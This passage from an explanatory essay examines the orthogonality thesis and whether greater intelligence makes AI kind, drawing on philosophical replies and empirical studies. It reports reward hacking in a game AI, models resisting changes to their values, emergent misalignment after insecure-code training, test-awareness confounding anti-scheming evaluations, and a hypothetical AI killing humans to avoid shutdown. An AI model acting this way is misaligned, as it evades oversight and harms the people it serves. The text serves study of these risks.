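In his reply to the argument from moral truth, Dung grants the strongest form of its premise about motivation. He asks what internalists mean by the premise, using the example of an amoralist, who reasons very well about morality but doesn't care about it. An amoralist could be a professor who writes excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong but feels no reluctance to be cruel.

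Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a professor could exist. They say that the professor isn't sincerely judging cruelty to be wrong, because they hold that a moral judgement always comes with some motivation. The professor uses the word "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong. Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict that clever beings will become kind.

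If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalism would imply only that it didn't mean what it said, which Dung says "is not comforting".

Two of the premises are plausible only on different senses of "grasping" a moral fact. If grasping a moral fact includes being moved by it, the premise about motivation is true by definition, but intelligence alone may not be enough to grasp moral facts. If it only means being able to state and apply the fact, a superintelligence could surely do that, but the premise about motivation becomes a doubtful claim about psychology. Many internalists claim only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. An AI might be neither, and it could also have other motives that outweigh the moral one.

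The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that as an agent learns, its sensitivity to the moral features of a situation develops together with its sensitivity to other features, so an AI could not easily lose its moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. He cites evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung answers that an AI might notice every moral feature and still have no wish to act on any of them. He argues that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals to acquire particular abilities.

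Dung finds little sign of this in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward that its designers specify. Designers can train a sophisticated system on almost any reward, including a foolish one. In one well-known case, a game-playing AI scored points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. Dung admits that this may not hold for the wide range of real-world tasks that a superintelligence could do, or for systems that learn in other ways.

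There is some reason to think that training favours certain goals. Designers who reward an agent in the game *Minecraft* only for finishing usually fail, because it almost never finishes by chance. They do better by also rewarding it for exploring and collecting resources. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related argument that the intelligence of living things is "inherently value-laden" because they learn what they need to survive and flourish, and it dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic. But even if neither training nor evolution ever produces a mind devoted to making paperclips, the values these arguments favour are curiosity, acquisition and survival, which a wolf can have without any concern for the deer it hunts.

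### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. The fear rests on two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Müller and Cannon think the premise about control requires general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, because an agent can escape control only if it can look beyond its immediate task. The premise about goals requires instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. People with general intelligence reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. A superintelligence with the same ability could question whether paperclips were worth making.

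Müller and Cannon imagine a successor to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. People who warn about AI expect such a system to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but they don't expect it to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. An AI that can reason about power stations and human psychology is already thinking about more than Go, so they see no reason why it wouldn't also think about ethics.

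Häggström replies that the AI can think about ethics as well as anyone, but an agent that can consider a thought may still be unable to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the AI will correctly reject the idea that keeping promises is better when the number of wins is the same. If "better" means "causes less suffering", the AI may accept the idea and still not care, because it wants to win at Go.

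He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, and thinks it sometimes would. But he doubts it would often revise them, because it would judge any revision by the goal it already had. He gives an exception in which a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maker and can read its code. The stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker adopts its goal, and offers a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return. The paperclip maker gives up its goal at once, because doing so leads to more paperclips.

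The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a machine built to maximise paperclips couldn't simply see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only of making them until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what his opponents deny. If all three premises of the argument from moral truth hold, that assumption fails. Häggström doubts that all three hold, a combination he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but he does not rule it out.

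Häggström's reply answers the charge that the fear of AI relies on a play on words, because both premises need only one sense of intelligence, skill in achieving goals. Müller and Cannon have a stronger argument when they point out that people don't work like his paperclip maker. Fox and Shulman's model was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to predict its surroundings and maximises a reward it has no way to revise. Humans often don't know what their final goals are, and they change them after reading a novel or having a child. An AI that resembled humans in this respect could change its goals too.

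But it need not change them for the better. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, another part of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish what an AI wants from what it wants to want. A person who is often cruel may wish to be kinder, and can use greater self-knowledge to become so. An AI might also wish to be different, but they expect that wish to be strange too.

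Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on the subject, suggested to Häggström that as an AI reflects on its goals, they might settle at one of several end points, depending on where they started. This possibility is intermediate between the orthogonality thesis, which implies that there are very many such points, and the argument from moral truth, which implies that there is only one. If there were a dozen, designers would have to find out which were good for humans and start the AI near one of them.

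### Why people expect clever machines to be kind

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, investigated whether the public infers a machine's morality from its intelligence. They ran nine preregistered studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. They report 3,895 participants in total, although the sample sizes they list for each study add up to 3,913.

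In four pilot studies, participants read about AI systems that differed in intelligence, or about one that had suddenly become more intelligent. They expected the more intelligent AI to be more moral. The researchers then compared a hypothetical AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. Some participants rated the character of Tom or OmegaAI after reading that he or it had very low intelligence, and again after reading that a breakthrough had made him or it superhumanly intelligent.

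Someone who believes in orthogonality could still accept that a more intelligent agent knows more about morality. So in their later studies Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence (such as understanding norms and predicting harm) and moral motivation (such as wanting to help and to be fair). They also told participants to think of intelligence only as an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are. The table gives the average change in one of these studies, which had 362 participants and used a scale from 1 to 7.

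| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.75 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The small rise in trust in Tom could be due to chance, and the evidence that OmegaAI seemed less dangerous is weak. When asked directly in the final study how the breakthrough would change each trait, participants expected both Tom and OmegaAI to become more trustworthy, more motivated to behave morally, and more dangerous.

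People therefore seem to assume a link between intelligence and good motives even when the definition of intelligence leaves motives out, and participants in this study assumed a stronger link for a machine than for a man. The study doesn't show whether the link exists. But people who find it obvious that a superintelligence would be kind may be applying a habit they formed by judging other people. Participants may also have been thinking of the AI assistants they already use, which are deliberately trained to be polite.

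### How current AI systems behave

Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that among the AI systems now in use, the more capable ones agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this mostly to safety training. Companies train a model to produce the kinds of answers that human raters prefer, give it written principles to follow, and search for failures before release. They say that a capable model without this training, or with its effects removed, does not show the same agreement.

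In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for the values behind language models' polite answers. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether one consistent set of preferences could explain the choices. Such a set explained the choices of larger and more capable models better. No developer would have chosen some of these preferences. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as highly as ten American lives. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, as we would expect from the argument about keeping one's goals.

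The researchers found that more capable models had more similar values, but suggested that this may be because the models learned from much the same text, in which case they are not independent cases. The method also forces a choice every time, so an indifferent or confused model can appear to have a preference. Even so, the finding counts against a simple version of the hope, in which more intelligent models would correct such prejudices by themselves.

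Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that an AI model can easily lose its good conduct. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. Afterwards, the model behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, saying that AIs should enslave humans and giving dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the model seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code.

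This small amount of training on code changed GPT-4o's behaviour in many other areas, and in later work the researchers found a higher rate of bad answers in GPT-4.1, a more capable model. If intelligence tended to make minds kind, one would expect GPT-4o to have resisted the training, or at least the harm to have been limited to code.

Tests of good conduct are also harder to interpret because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research trained two models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from users or quietly breaking rules. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by one of the models, o3, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models' reasoning also contained more references to possibly being in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

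Decisions about which models to release could add a selection effect. If companies hold back models that fail their safety tests, the models the public sees will look better behaved than AI models in general.

### The hopeful reading

A more optimistic view is that designers could make a superintelligence safer by giving it many goals. Any agent pursuing a goal, even one that only makes paperclips, has to rank its options and decide whether a large gain justifies a risk of losing everything, so in a limited sense it has values. An agent with thousands of competing goals, as humans have, must make many more such judgements. It may hesitate before doing anything drastic, because almost any drastic act would damage something it values.

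This is sensible advice about design, but it weakens the orthogonality thesis only a little. Ranking steps by how many paperclips they produce is not moral reasoning in the ordinary sense, and the final goal remains as arbitrary as before. Having many goals does not guarantee caution either, since human rulers with many competing goals have still started wars. Agents seldom need a perfect answer before they act, so they can act without comparing every combination of 1,000 goals, which would take about 10³⁰¹ operations, far more than any computer could perform.

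Betley's experiment offers a better reason for hope. If training a model to deceive programmers also makes it praise tyranny, then the model must have learned from human writing that the two go together. Honesty, mercy and fairness may be linked in the same way, so that training in some of them strengthens the rest. Developers would then not have to specify every virtue separately, which would greatly help anyone trying to build a kind AI. But this depends on the human writing that supplies the links and on developers who train the model toward good behavior.

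### What experiment could show that kindness arises unaided

Models that companies have trained to behave well cannot show that intelligence produces good behaviour. Suppose light safety training leaves any model misbehaving 10 percent of the time and heavy training reduces this to 2 percent, whatever the model's size. If companies train their small models lightly and their large models heavily, misbehaviour will seem to fall as models grow more intelligent, even though intelligence has no effect.

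Leaving out the safety training would not be enough. A language model that has had none has still read sermons, novels and letters of apology, so any kindness it shows may be a copy of ours. A proper test would have to remove both influences:

1. Researchers build a simulated world in which some creatures are too weak to repay help or take revenge.
2. They train agents from scratch in it, without human writing, giving them many different goals that do not include anyone else's welfare.
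3. They vary how capable the agents become, and repeat the training from many starting points.
4. They measure whether an agent gives up some of what it wants to help the weak creatures when no other agent can find out.
5. They state beforehand what result would count against the claim.

If the more capable agents helped more whatever goals they started with, that would be the first real evidence that kindness arises from intelligence in general. If they helped only when others could see, they would have learned to cooperate, as Axelrod's programs did. If capability made no difference, a defender of the idea could still say that benevolence appears only above some threshold, or only in minds that can reason about right and wrong.

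The last reply raises a practical problem. The argument from moral truth applies to minds that can understand moral arguments, and so far the only machines that can discuss such arguments learned to do so from human text. Researchers could filter moral language out of that text but would struggle to remove it all, since even a cookery book contains some ethics if it advises giving guests the best portion.

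A cheaper experiment would give language models of several sizes the same narrow training in cruelty. Researchers would then let the models reflect at length, without correcting them, and see whether the larger ones returned to kindness. If they did, that would be grounds to hope that the values in human writing are hard to remove from an intelligent mind. The result would be much weaker evidence about an AI or an alien that had never read human writing.
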